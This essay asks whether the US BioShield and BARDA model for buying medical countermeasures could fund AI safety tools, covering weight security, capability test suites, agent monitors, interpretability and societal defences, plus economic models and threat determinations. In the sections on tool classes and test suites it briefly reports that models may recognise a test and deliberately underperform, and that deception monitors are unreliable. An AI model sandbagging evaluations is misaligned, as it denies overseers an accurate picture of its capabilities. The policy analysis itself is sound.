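# BARDA and Project BioShield as a model for funding AI safety tools

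## Why the United States created Project BioShield and BARDA

Project BioShield is a United States government programme that buys medicines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack, often years before they are fully developed. Congress created it in 2004 and in 2006 added the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in the Department of Health and Human Services. BARDA pays companies to take promising products through the late stages of development, and it also runs the BioShield purchases. Officials call the products medical countermeasures, which include drugs, vaccines, diagnostics and devices that prevent, detect or treat harm from an attack or an outbreak.

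Unlike many other goods the federal government buys, medical countermeasures needed a special law because of how companies decide which drugs to develop.

### A market with one customer

The anthrax attacks of September and October 2001 prompted officials to review the vaccines and treatments they had for such attacks, and they found few. According to the White House, in *President Details Project BioShield* (2003), smallpox vaccines differed little from those of the 1960s, and some treatments for radiation and chemical exposure had hardly changed since the 1970s. Other areas of medicine had advanced over the same decades, with heart attacks becoming far less deadly and survival rates for many cancers rising. J. Leighton Read, a venture capitalist speaking for the biotechnology industry's trade association, told Congress in *BIO Testimony on Project BioShield* (2003) that of 57 diagnostics,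 vaccines and treatments on a Defense Department advisory board's priority list, only the anthrax and smallpox vaccines were available.

The usual explanation is that drugs for biological attacks lack a commercial market. A company considering a new drug weighs the likely sales against the cost of development and the chance of failure. A heart drug has existing patients and somebody to pay for it, but a drug for anthrax attacks may never be used because an attack may never happen. The only large customer is the federal government, which keeps a reserve of emergency medicines and supplies called the Strategic National Stockpile. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), points out that a developer could not know whether the government would buy a product for the stockpile, or at what price. Smallpox is the extreme case because it survives only in American and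 Russian freezers, so a drug for it has no ordinary patients. The Institute for Progress, in *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022), uses smallpox as a clear example of where commercial markets would leave work undone.

Industry representatives also pointed to the cost of bringing one treatment to market, which they put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Read said his company, Aviron, took on a nasal influenza vaccine that had already been through more than twenty years of government-sponsored clinical trials. Getting it to its final evaluation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took another eight years and more than $300 million, because late-stage development and manufacturing to FDA standards cost far more than either side had expected. Private investors put up that money because a successful product can sell for many hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but nobody could show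 them similar sales for a plague vaccine.

Most of this evidence comes directly or indirectly from the companies, which stood to gain from public money. But the lack of countermeasures supports their account, and so does their behaviour after 2004, when most of them still stayed away even though the government had billions of dollars to spend.

Anthony Fauci, then head of the government's infectious-disease research institute, described two groups of companies in his testimony to the House of Representatives, *BioShield* (2003). Some had started developing countermeasures at their own risk and mainly wanted assurance that the government would buy the products if they succeeded, with money that did not depend on Congress's vote each year. Others were reluctant to start at all, and in many cases the institute's offers of research money did not persuade them.

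Fauci and Read both called the two ways of paying "push" and "pull." Push funding pays for work as a company does it, whether or not the work succeeds. If the health department funds a safety trial and the trial shows that the drug damages the liver, the company keeps the money. Pull funding is a promise to pay only if the company delivers a result. If the department offers to buy 100,000 doses of a working drug and the company never produces one, the company gets nothing.

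The main difference is that taxpayers bear the loss from a failed drug under push funding, while the company and its investors bear it under pull funding. Pull funding also requires more of the government at the outset, because it must describe the product it wants well enough to promise to pay for it. Fauci argued for pull funding only on the condition that the government could do this.

### Two laws in three years

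On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush announced Project BioShield in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2003) and asked for almost $6 billion for vaccines and treatments against agents such as anthrax, botulinum toxin, Ebola and plague. The White House set out the project's three parts a few days later. The government would get money to buy new countermeasures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most federal medical research, would be able to award grants more quickly, and the FDA would be able to allow unapproved products in an emergency.

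Congress took eighteen months to act on the proposal. The White House had asked for a permanent fund with no fixed ceiling, but Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for ten years in what became known as the Special Reserve Fund. Bush signed the Project BioShield Act on 21 July 2004 and, in his *Remarks on Signing the Project BioShield Act of 2004*, described the government as "a willing buyer" for new medical technologies. Spread evenly, the fund came to only $560 million a year for all threats combined, roughly what Read expected a single successful commercial product to earn.

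The new law relied mostly on pull funding, meaning a promise to buy the finished product, and the response disappointed its backers. After the signing, Ted Agres reported in *Companies On the Fence About Biodefense* that most companies were still waiting for further legislation. Large drug firms feared lawsuits over vaccines with harmful side effects, and a promise to buy a vaccine does not reduce that risk. In February 2005, Fauci told senators that BioShield "needs to go further", California Healthline reported in *Bush Administration Officials Call for Revisions to Project BioShield at Senate Hearing*.

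The problem for small firms was cash. Under the 2004 rules, the health department could pay a company only once it delivered a substantial portion of the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). A firm with a good laboratory result and an NIH grant therefore had to find other money for the most expensive years of development, which people in the industry call the valley of death. Senator Richard Burr held a hearing on the problem in June 2005 (U.S. Senate, *Crossing the Valley of Death*, 2005). Burr thought that BioShield was coping with the near-term threats of anthrax, smallpox and botulism. But he doubted that small and medium-sized companies could pay for the later safety and animal studies needed to make their products eligible for purchase, and several had told him that their investors regarded biodefence work as neutral at best.

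This episode may show that pull funding cannot create a new industry by itself, but the early record is also consistent with the weaker claim that this particular promise was too small and too doubtful. Read had complained in 2003 that the proposal authorised the government to buy but did not oblige it to. The later record does not settle the question, because Congress then changed both halves of the arrangement at once.

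President Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act on 19 December 2006. On the same day, the health department cancelled the first and largest BioShield contract, an order for a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen. On the push side, the act created BARDA to fund advanced development. A forerunner bill in the U.S. Senate (2006) defined this as the work that follows basic research and preclinical development (laboratory and animal studies) and leads towards commercial-scale manufacture in a form that meets the regulator's requirements. On the pull side, the act let the health department pay part of a BioShield contract's price before delivery, when the company reached agreed milestones.

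The trade press and the industry both saw the law as a way to fix BioShield. CIDRAP News, in *Congress passes public health preparedness bill* (2006), called the new agency an attempt to revive a "languishing" programme, and the biotechnology trade association, BIO (2006), welcomed it as an answer to the valley of death. The law had other motives too. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, mentions the flawed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the fear of an influenza pandemic. BARDA's responsibilities have included pandemic influenza and emerging diseases from the start.

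### One drug through the pipeline

The pieces are easier to follow with a single product, so take an imaginary pill against Marburg virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever.

A university laboratory finds a compound that stops the virus from multiplying in cells and keeps infected animals alive. An NIH grant pays for this basic research up to what Fauci called proof of concept, when the idea looks sound but nobody has a medicine yet.

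A small company licenses the compound. It now has to work out how to make the pill in large quantities with consistent quality, find a safe dose in healthy volunteers, and run larger animal studies. BARDA signs a contract to pay the company for these tasks over several years. The Congressional Research Service notes that BARDA typically uses such contracts for products not yet mature enough for a BioShield purchase.

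Once the data look good enough, BARDA moves from funding the pill to buying it. It signs a BioShield contract for a stated number of doses at a stated price, which current law allows up to ten years before it expects delivery. Before it signs, the Secretary of Homeland Security must have issued a material threat determination, a formal finding that Marburg virus threatens the population enough to affect national security. The health secretary must also have concluded, from the data so far, that the pill is likely to qualify for FDA approval within ten years.

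The government can stockpile BioShield products while the FDA is still reviewing them. The anthrax treatment raxibacumab and a botulism antitoxin both entered the stockpile this way and won approval later. If an attack came before a product was approved, the health secretary could authorise its emergency use. The company still has to seek full approval under its contract, and the government still has to replace the product when it expires.

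Few products go through every stage, because most drug candidates fail and some successful ones enter late. For example, Neupogen, a drug that boosts the growth of blood cells, already had FDA approval for other uses when the government bought it through BioShield to treat radiation sickness. The smallpox products came closer to going through every stage. By the Institute for Progress's count, BARDA had led the advanced development of two smallpox antivirals and one vaccine through FDA approval by 2022, and all three were in the stockpile.

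At each handover, the pill comes under a different agency's budget and priorities, and its progress can easily stall. NIH might fund research on a virus that BARDA has no plans for, or BARDA might develop a drug that the stockpile has no money to keep. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) is meant to prevent this. The health department set it up in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. Its members come from the health agencies and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs. They agree on a list of priority threats, decide which countermeasures the country needs against them, and publish a strategy and a multi-year budget so that companies can see what the government is likely to want.

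PHEMCE coordinates and proposes, but it depends on Congress for money. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, or ASPR (2026), the part of the health department that houses BARDA, reports a PHEMCE estimate that a well-developed set of countermeasures against all the priority threats would cost $66.9 billion over five years. If funding stayed at its 2026 level, the shortfall would be $33.5 billion. An agency that wants a larger budget has reason to publish such a large estimate, and this one includes research and upkeep as well as purchases. Even so, it suggests that twenty years of laws and contracts have not fixed the lack of a commercial market. The government is still nearly the only customer, and at current funding it would pay for about half of what its planners think it needs.

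### The question for AI safety tools

Which parts of this system would work for AI safety tools? An AI safety tool is a product or service that makes AI systems safer or limits the harm they do. Examples include systems that protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft and systems that monitor what AI models do. The comparison is attractive for tools that would protect the public but have too few paying customers to justify their development. Whether many real tools fit this description is an empirical question, and some may well fit it while others do not.

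The system also does not have to carry over whole. It has six main features, and each rests on its own assumptions:

- Threat finding. An official decides which dangers justify spending public money. Biological agents come in a fairly stable list, and AI risks may not.
- Development funding. BARDA pays for the costly middle stage of a drug's life, which helps only if AI safety tools get stuck at a similar stage.
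- The purchase guarantee, which requires a buyer who can say in advance what the finished product must do.
- Proof of effect. The FDA decides whether a drug works, and AI safety tools have no such regulator.
- Multi-year money, so that a promise to buy outlasts the Congress that made it.
- The stockpile. A vaccine keeps for years in a warehouse. A tool that engineers built for one generation of AI models may be of little use against the next.

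## What counts as an AI safety tool that a government could buy

Under a BioShield contract, the government buys a stated number of doses, which a company delivers to a warehouse. A government that copied this arrangement for AI would need safety products that a supplier can deliver. AI safety tools therefore make up only part of AI safety. They are software or equipment that the buyer can run, or services that the supplier can perform to an agreed standard.

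Safety research produces knowledge, which becomes a tool that a government can buy only when someone builds a product from it. Suppose researchers discover that a certain pattern of activity inside a model tends to appear when its answer is deceptive. They publish a paper, but there is nothing to install. If a company then writes software that looks for the pattern in a working model and raises an alarm, it has a product that it can price, update and sell. Medicine has a similar sequence, in which NIH supports the research and BARDA then supports development.

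Much of what makes AI models safer can't be bought as a separate product, because developers do the work on their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists safeguards that developers build in during training, such as removing harmful material from the training data and training a model to resist misuse. Some of this work could still become products that a government could buy. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data.

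### Five classes of tool

| Class | What the buyer would get | Who would run it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights and data centres | Access controls, encryption, and hardware that keeps weights unreadable to thieves | Frontier developers and data-centre operators | The parts are familiar from ordinary computer security; a complete system probably needs years of engineering |
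| Test suites for dangerous capabilities | Tasks and scoring that show whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack | Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators | In regular use, though some models can recognise a test |
| Monitors for deployed agents | Software that watches what an AI agent does and can stop it | Companies that deploy agents and developers that host them | Filters work fairly well; detectors of deception are unreliable |
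| Interpretability tools | Software that examines a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour | Developers, and evaluators with access to the weights | Mostly research |
| Defences for society | Automated repair of vulnerable software, screening of DNA orders, detection of AI-generated abuse material | Software maintainers, infrastructure operators, DNA suppliers and online platforms | Uneven: some methods are ready and others are research goals |

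Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) classes the main protections for weights as applied security engineering. These include access control, management of the keys that unlock the weights, checks on suppliers, and confidential computing, in which chips keep data protected while they process it. Most of these measures would be familiar to a bank. The hard part is making them work together in a data centre where thousands of chips need the weights at once.

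Test suites are further along because developers already depend on them. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which commonly require them to test a new model's capabilities before they decide on safeguards. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, so they added protections as a precaution. A growing weakness of these tests, Casper and Mindermann warn, is that a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

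An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A monitor might check the agent's requests and block one that would delete a customer database. The simplest tools of this kind filter a model's inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates these filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitors that check a model's internal workings for signs of deception are efficient when they work, but they are not yet robust.

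Interpretability tools would let an evaluator check why a model behaves as it does, whereas a test suite shows only that it behaved well when tested. But current interpretability methods rest on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice, according to the same report.

Defences for society protect the targets of an attack rather than change the AI model. Software repair is now the most pressing example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws, and it withheld the model from public release (Center for a New American Security, *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, 2026). Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A repair tool would write a fix for each flaw, check that the software still works and send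 the fix to the people who maintain it.

### Who already pays for safety

Companies buy or build safety tools when a failure would cost them money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. A bank will not trust its core business to an unreliable model, so the developer that solves the problem wins customers. Trout argues that competition should therefore produce plenty of investment in preventing frequent accidents that hurt the customer, because this kind of safety is hard to separate from quality.

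Insurers have noticed the same demand. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups offer cover for AI failures, and Trout thinks it is much harder to claim a serious market failure for small and medium-sized accidents when such cover has both buyers and sellers. He works for one of those start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but this part of his argument weakens the case for a law requiring everyone to buy such cover.

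Demand for safety tools varies with the customer. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge a product's risks and do not bear the harm it causes to others. When developers use their most capable models internally, for example to write software or do research, there is no outside customer to ask for a monitor.

Agent monitors fit this account best. According to Casper and Mindermann, worries about reliability and security are among the main barriers to adopting agents, so a good monitor helps developers sell them. Weight security also has private buyers, because a developer whose weights leak loses its most valuable asset to a competitor. The biodefence companies of 2003 had no comparable private buyers.

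### Why some tools may still be undersupplied

A private buyer counts only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business and cost the public another $20 billion in damage from cyberattacks. A security system that cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $20 million a year to the developer, but $220 million a year to the developer and the public together. The developer will therefore spend much less on security than the public would want.

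High fixed costs can keep a worthwhile tool from being built even when there is no harm to outsiders. For example, an interpretability tool might cost $50 million to develop and be worth $15 million to each of five frontier developers. None of them would build it alone. A vendor could sell it to all five for up to $75 million in total, but would lose money if two of them didn't buy it. With so few possible customers, investors may not fund the tool.

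Spillovers are the benefits of an invention that go to people who did not pay for it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) applies the idea to safety techniques. A company that shares a breakthrough pays the whole cost, and its competitors use the result for free. The company may therefore do less of this work or keep it secret. But the argument is stronger for research than for tools. Competitors can copy a published method, but vendors can charge them for working software or for access to a test suite. A government that wants to correct for spillovers would often do better to fund research than to buy products.

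There is little direct evidence that safety tools are undersupplied. Trout points to press reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Arbel adds that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave it only 1% to 2%. This evidence suggests that developers neglect rare disasters in favour of problems that customers notice. But it concerns research budgets and priorities, and doesn't show that a useful tool went unbuilt because it had no buyer.

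Unlike the small biodefence companies, which were short of money, frontier developers can pay for almost any safety tool on the list, but it is uncertain whether they will. Arbel compares them to the large drug companies, which had the money to work on rare diseases but ignored them until Congress offered a tax credit in 1983.

### What the economic models add

Economists have begun to model these incentives, mostly by treating AI as a supply chain in which one company makes a general-purpose model and others adapt it for customers.

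Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that builds on it. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist can add more. The paper finds that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no minimum at all.

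A simple example using their equations shows why. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns one unit of revenue, which the two companies split evenly, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.45, the developer can cut its contribution to zero, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.225, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.0225, and safety drops to 0.45. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable minimums on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. Their model treats safety as a single number and assumes a particular shape for costs, so it can show that a minimum on the specialist alone can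 reduce safety, but not how often this happens.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the market in more detail and does not find the trap. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost the agencies money, and safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Each agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever training it needs beyond the provider's to reach it. Competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

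The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates fees with each one separately and captures only part of the gain. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but separate negotiations don't bring that about. Tsoy finds that minimum standards and fines raise investment but reduce profits, and that very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies also raise investment, at public expense, although the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

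This is a respectable case for intervention, but it covers the wrong accidents for a BioShield-style programme because it leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, and his main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three developers racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any one of them ruins all three, so each developer considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while it keeps the better odds of winning the commercial prize. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the race through the most dangerous period takes 18 months. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would lengthen that period to 69 months.

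Gan's main results hold the share of computing power used for safety at 5%, so they concern speed. When he raises that share to 25% for every developer, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit. The effect is small largely because he assumes steeply diminishing returns, with five times the safety computing yielding only about 1.6 times the learning. The 75% comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not offer it as an estimate. A tool that worked far better than his formula allows would change the result. Still, his model illustrates a limit of buying tools, since a purchase does not reduce the reward for going faster.

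### The objection that developers should pay

Frontier developers create much of the risk that safety tools would reduce, and they earn money from the same models. Anthrax vaccines are different because their makers did not create anthrax, and nobody could make a terrorist pay for the vaccine. If taxpayers buy frontier developers' security systems, they cover a normal business cost and make risky development cheaper. Developers may also cut their own spending in response.

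Governments can make AI developers pay for safety tools in several ways. A regulator can require a monitor or a test as a condition of releasing a model. Liability law can make a developer compensate victims, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. Insurance replaces that possible future cost with a yearly premium, which an insurer can lower for companies that take precautions.

Recent incidents support this side. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many of them, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Enforcement is currently weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody audits developers' safety frameworks to a common standard. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan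 points out that it sets no penalties.

A company can pay damages only until it goes bankrupt. Trout estimated that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. Based on 2025 finances, he judged that the largest technology companies could survive a claim of that size but many AI start-ups might not. He expected insurers to cover catastrophic risks only if the law required developers to buy the cover, ideally from a single specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. American nuclear operators set up such a mutual and a joint inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the inspections now affect what each operator pays for insurance.

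Such an insurer would have its own reasons to pay for safety tools that reduce claims. Trout expects it to support work on controlling untrustworthy agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. He does not expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' current products.

Arbel replies that nobody can install a tool that does not exist, even if a rule requires it. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," he writes. Volvo made that belt standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. Arbel would use tax credits and government purchasing to develop the methods that a later law could require. A legal deadline can sometimes force companies to invent what they need, so his argument is stronger when nobody knows what to build than when a tool only needs more engineering work.

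The two positions can also be combined, because the government can organise the work and charge developers for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula for this method, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million, while a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no addition. The scheme rewards work that several companies find useful, but it also gives them a reason to agree to support each other's projects. Trout recognises that it would need protection against collusion, and nobody has tried it on anything like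 AI safety.

### Which tools are missing, and which money could produce them

The strength of the reply depends on which tools are out of reach. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the fields they knew and scored areas from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, for a maximum of 25.

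Tests and monitors scored highly. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Tests for CBRN capabilities scored 20.22, tests for deception and related behaviour 20.19, and monitoring of agents 19.70. The highest-ranked area, at 21.25, was research on how abilities emerge as models grow, which produces knowledge rather than a tool.

Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Some involved security engineering, including protecting model weights, and the rest involved understanding in depth how models work. O'Brien and colleagues think both groups probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

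The exact ranking means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. The researchers also recruited many respondents for having written leading papers in the listed areas, and people tend to think well of their own field. A small team can write a test suite but cannot redesign a data centre's security, so the broad split is more believable than the ranking. The survey mostly left out defences for society and concentrated on the model and its immediate surroundings.

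The case for making companies pay for agent monitors is strong because basic versions exist, customers want them, and companies that deploy agents are harmed by many of the agents' failures. A rule could require developers to monitor the agents they use internally, where there is no pressure from customers. Public money has a smaller role, perhaps in funding monitors that track the combined behaviour of agents from many companies.

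The case for government funding of model weight security depends on the task. Developers should pay to protect their own property, and a regulator can require them to adopt measures that already exist. The case for public funding is stronger for shared components that would withstand the most capable thieves, such as new hardware, because these need years of work and much of the benefit goes to the public. Even then, a government could recover the cost from a handful of rich companies.

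Public involvement matters more for test suites than large sums of money do. A developer that writes its own test has an interest in passing it, so a government has good reason to commission independent tests, and it can charge developers to use them. If $10 million does buy measurable progress, financing test suites is a much smaller problem than financing late-stage drug development.

The reply is strongest for interpretability, since no law can usefully require a method that does not work reliably. But for the same reason, interpretability is a poor candidate for a purchase guarantee today. Most of it is still research and needs the equivalent of an NIH grant before anyone could write a contract for a finished product.

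Defences for society come closest to the missing market that led to BioShield. For example, the users of a software repair tool would include maintainers of widely used free software, who may have no budget for it and did not build the AI that finds the flaws. Charging developers would not reach every source of the danger, because anyone can download some capable models and remove their safeguards. Casper and Mindermann put these open models only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A levy on frontier developers could still help pay for the defences, but somebody other than the users would have to order them. Detection of AI-generated child abuse material is an exception, because the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting platforms to adopt common standards. A regulator could require that without buying anything.

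## Material threat determinations

BioShield money is normally available only for threats that have a material threat determination from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The legal test, in the U.S. Code's *§ 247d–6b*, is whether an agent presents "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security".

The test concerns threats to the population, so a poison that an assassin might use on one ambassador would probably fail it. Congress did not define "material" or "sufficient", or set a minimum number of deaths or a minimum probability, so the secretary has wide discretion.

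### From a finding to a purchase

Marburg virus already has a material threat determination, so the hypothetical Marburg pill from earlier can show how a determination leads to a purchase under current law.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security continually assesses CBRN threats and decides which agents meet the test. The secretary consults the health secretary and can use intelligence at any level of classification.
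2. The health secretary estimates what exposure to Marburg virus would do to public health and decides whether the country needs a countermeasure against it. An agent could meet the Homeland Security test and still fail here, for example if ordinary hospital care already dealt with it.
3. The health secretary checks which products exist. The department publishes the results but leaves out anything that would reveal a weakness in the country's defences.
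4. If nothing suitable exists, the two secretaries may ask the President to approve a public call for a Marburg drug. Where practicable, their proposal estimates the number of doses and the price and sets minimum standards of safety and effectiveness. It also promises to open the reserve fund to the first product that qualifies, provided Congress has supplied the money.
5. The health secretary judges the pill itself. If the FDA has not approved it, the data must point to approval within ten years. The secretary also considers how many doses the stockpile needs, whether the company could deliver them within ten years, and whether the pill lacks a significant commercial market.
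6. The health secretary decides to use the reserve fund and notifies Congress, and BARDA negotiates the contract.

The public call is optional, and a company can win a contract without one.

Congress receives separate notices about threats and purchases. The two secretaries send it every current determination by 15 March each year, and they must promptly tell the health and homeland security committees of both chambers about any new one. Notices of purchases go to the health and appropriations committees. Where the information is available, these notices list the possible suppliers and the department's reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress controls the money for both the determinations and the purchases, but it does not vote on either.

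Older descriptions of the process can mislead because the rules have changed. Until 2013 the law allowed eight years for a product to qualify for approval, and it now allows ten. Until December 2016 the President also had to approve each use of the reserve fund, but now only the public call needs the President's signature. An online copy of the U.S. Code's *Strategic National Stockpile and security countermeasure procurements* still shows both old rules.

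After the 2016 change, one department names the threats and another spends the money. This division is useful because a department that did both could increase its own budget by adding threats to the list.

### What a determination does not do

A determination starts with a risk assessment but is different from one. According to *National Preparedness*, a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, Homeland Security carries out both terrorism risk assessments, which compare many agents with one another, and material threat assessments, which support the determinations.

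An archived government page, PHEMCE's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, describes how the department ranks agents by relative risk and studies the highest-ranked ones further. For each of these, analysts review the intelligence and build a "highly plausible" attack scenario. For anthrax, they would ask how a terrorist could obtain the bacteria, grow enough and spread them, and how the weather would affect the cloud. A model then estimates how many people would be exposed, and at what levels. The health department uses that estimate to work out the effect on public health.

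The estimate describes what would happen if the attack took place, and the determination based on it is either yes or no. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exposing a million people, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing 10,000. Each would expose 100 people a year on average. Both could receive determinations, and readers of the list could not tell which attack was more likely. Congress can see from the list which threats are eligible for money, but the list is little help in deciding how to divide the money among them.

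These judgements also require officials in two departments to agree on sensitive technical matters. GAO argued that written procedures would help keep those agreements in place after the officials who made them leave.

An emergency declaration lets officials act on a crisis that has begun or seems close, while a material threat determination can stand for years without an attack. The two are linked because a material threat is among the grounds on which the health secretary can allow emergency use of an unapproved product.

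A determination also allows the health department to buy countermeasures but does not require it to, whereas Homeland Security must keep assessing threats. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service listed 14 agents or groups of agents with determinations. After ten years of BioShield, the health department had signed contracts for countermeasures against five of them.

### The agents on the list and the threats left off it

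The health department publishes a list of priority threats, ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, and marks the ones that have a determination.

| Class | Priority threats with a determination | Priority threats without one |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anthrax, including multidrug-resistant strains; smallpox; plague; tularaemia; glanders; melioidosis; typhus; botulinum toxin; Ebola; Marburg; SARS-related coronaviruses, including the one that causes COVID-19 | Pandemic influenza; emerging infectious diseases |
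| Chemical | Nerve agents; hydrogen cyanide; cyanide salts; blister agents; pharmaceutical-based agents, including opioids | Chlorine; phosgene |
| Radiological and nuclear | Radiological and nuclear agents | None |

The list has changed slowly. Early in the programme, Homeland Security had issued determinations for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices, according to The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*. By 2014 it had added agents such as Ebola, plague and cyanide. Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, had a determination in 2014 but is not on the current list.

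The coronaviruses are the most instructive addition. Neither the 2014 list of determinations nor a later list of priority threats, which Global & Disaster Medicine reproduced, named this family of viruses, which went on to cause the COVID-19 pandemic. The later list did include "emerging infectious diseases", so planners had expected that a new disease might appear. Homeland Security's process starts with deliberate attacks, which may explain the omission, since a list of known weapons will tend to miss unexpected natural outbreaks.

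Pandemic influenza is a recognised threat but has no material threat determination, so it is normally ineligible for BioShield's guaranteed purchases. PHEMCE's leaders can still make it a priority on their own authority, BARDA can fund work on it, and the ordinary stockpile budget can pay for supplies. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Procurement of Security Countermeasures for Strategic National Stockpile*, Congress barred the original reserve fund from paying for products against natural disease unless they also qualified as security countermeasures. To use some of that fund for pandemic influenza in 2009, lawmakers had to pass a law moving $137 million out of it. More recently, according to ASPR, separate money for H5N1 bird flu has supported diagnostic tests and helped keep antivirals ready.

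Countermeasures for an unlisted threat can therefore still receive plenty of public money, but their advocates have to persuade Congress to provide it each time. Companies have less warning of what the government will buy and less reason to invest early.

A product that already has emergency authorisation may not need a material threat determination. The legal definition of a security countermeasure has a separate branch for these products, and read literally, that branch does not mention a material threat. But the Congressional Research Service describes a determination as a condition of every BioShield contract.

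### Who could make such a finding about AI

Officials could not use the present law to fund AI safety tools, because the threat must be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent and the product must be a drug, a biological product or a medical device. If an AI model helped someone grow smallpox, the government could buy more smallpox vaccine, because smallpox is on the list of material threats, but it could not use the reserve fund to buy software that screens orders for smallpox DNA.

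AI's closest equivalent to a material threat determination comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

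The designation has modest consequences. A developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

The order also does not require the government to buy anything as a result of the designation. Another part of the order told the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes could support developers of advanced AI tools for finding software flaws. That comes close to public funding for a safety tool, but the grants would have to come from money Congress had already provided, and they would not depend on the NSA director's decision.

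The NSA director also decides something narrower than the Secretary of Homeland Security does. A score on a cyber test measures a model's capability, not the danger to the population that a material threat determination covers. A weaker model that anyone can download may threaten more people than a very capable one that its developer guards well.

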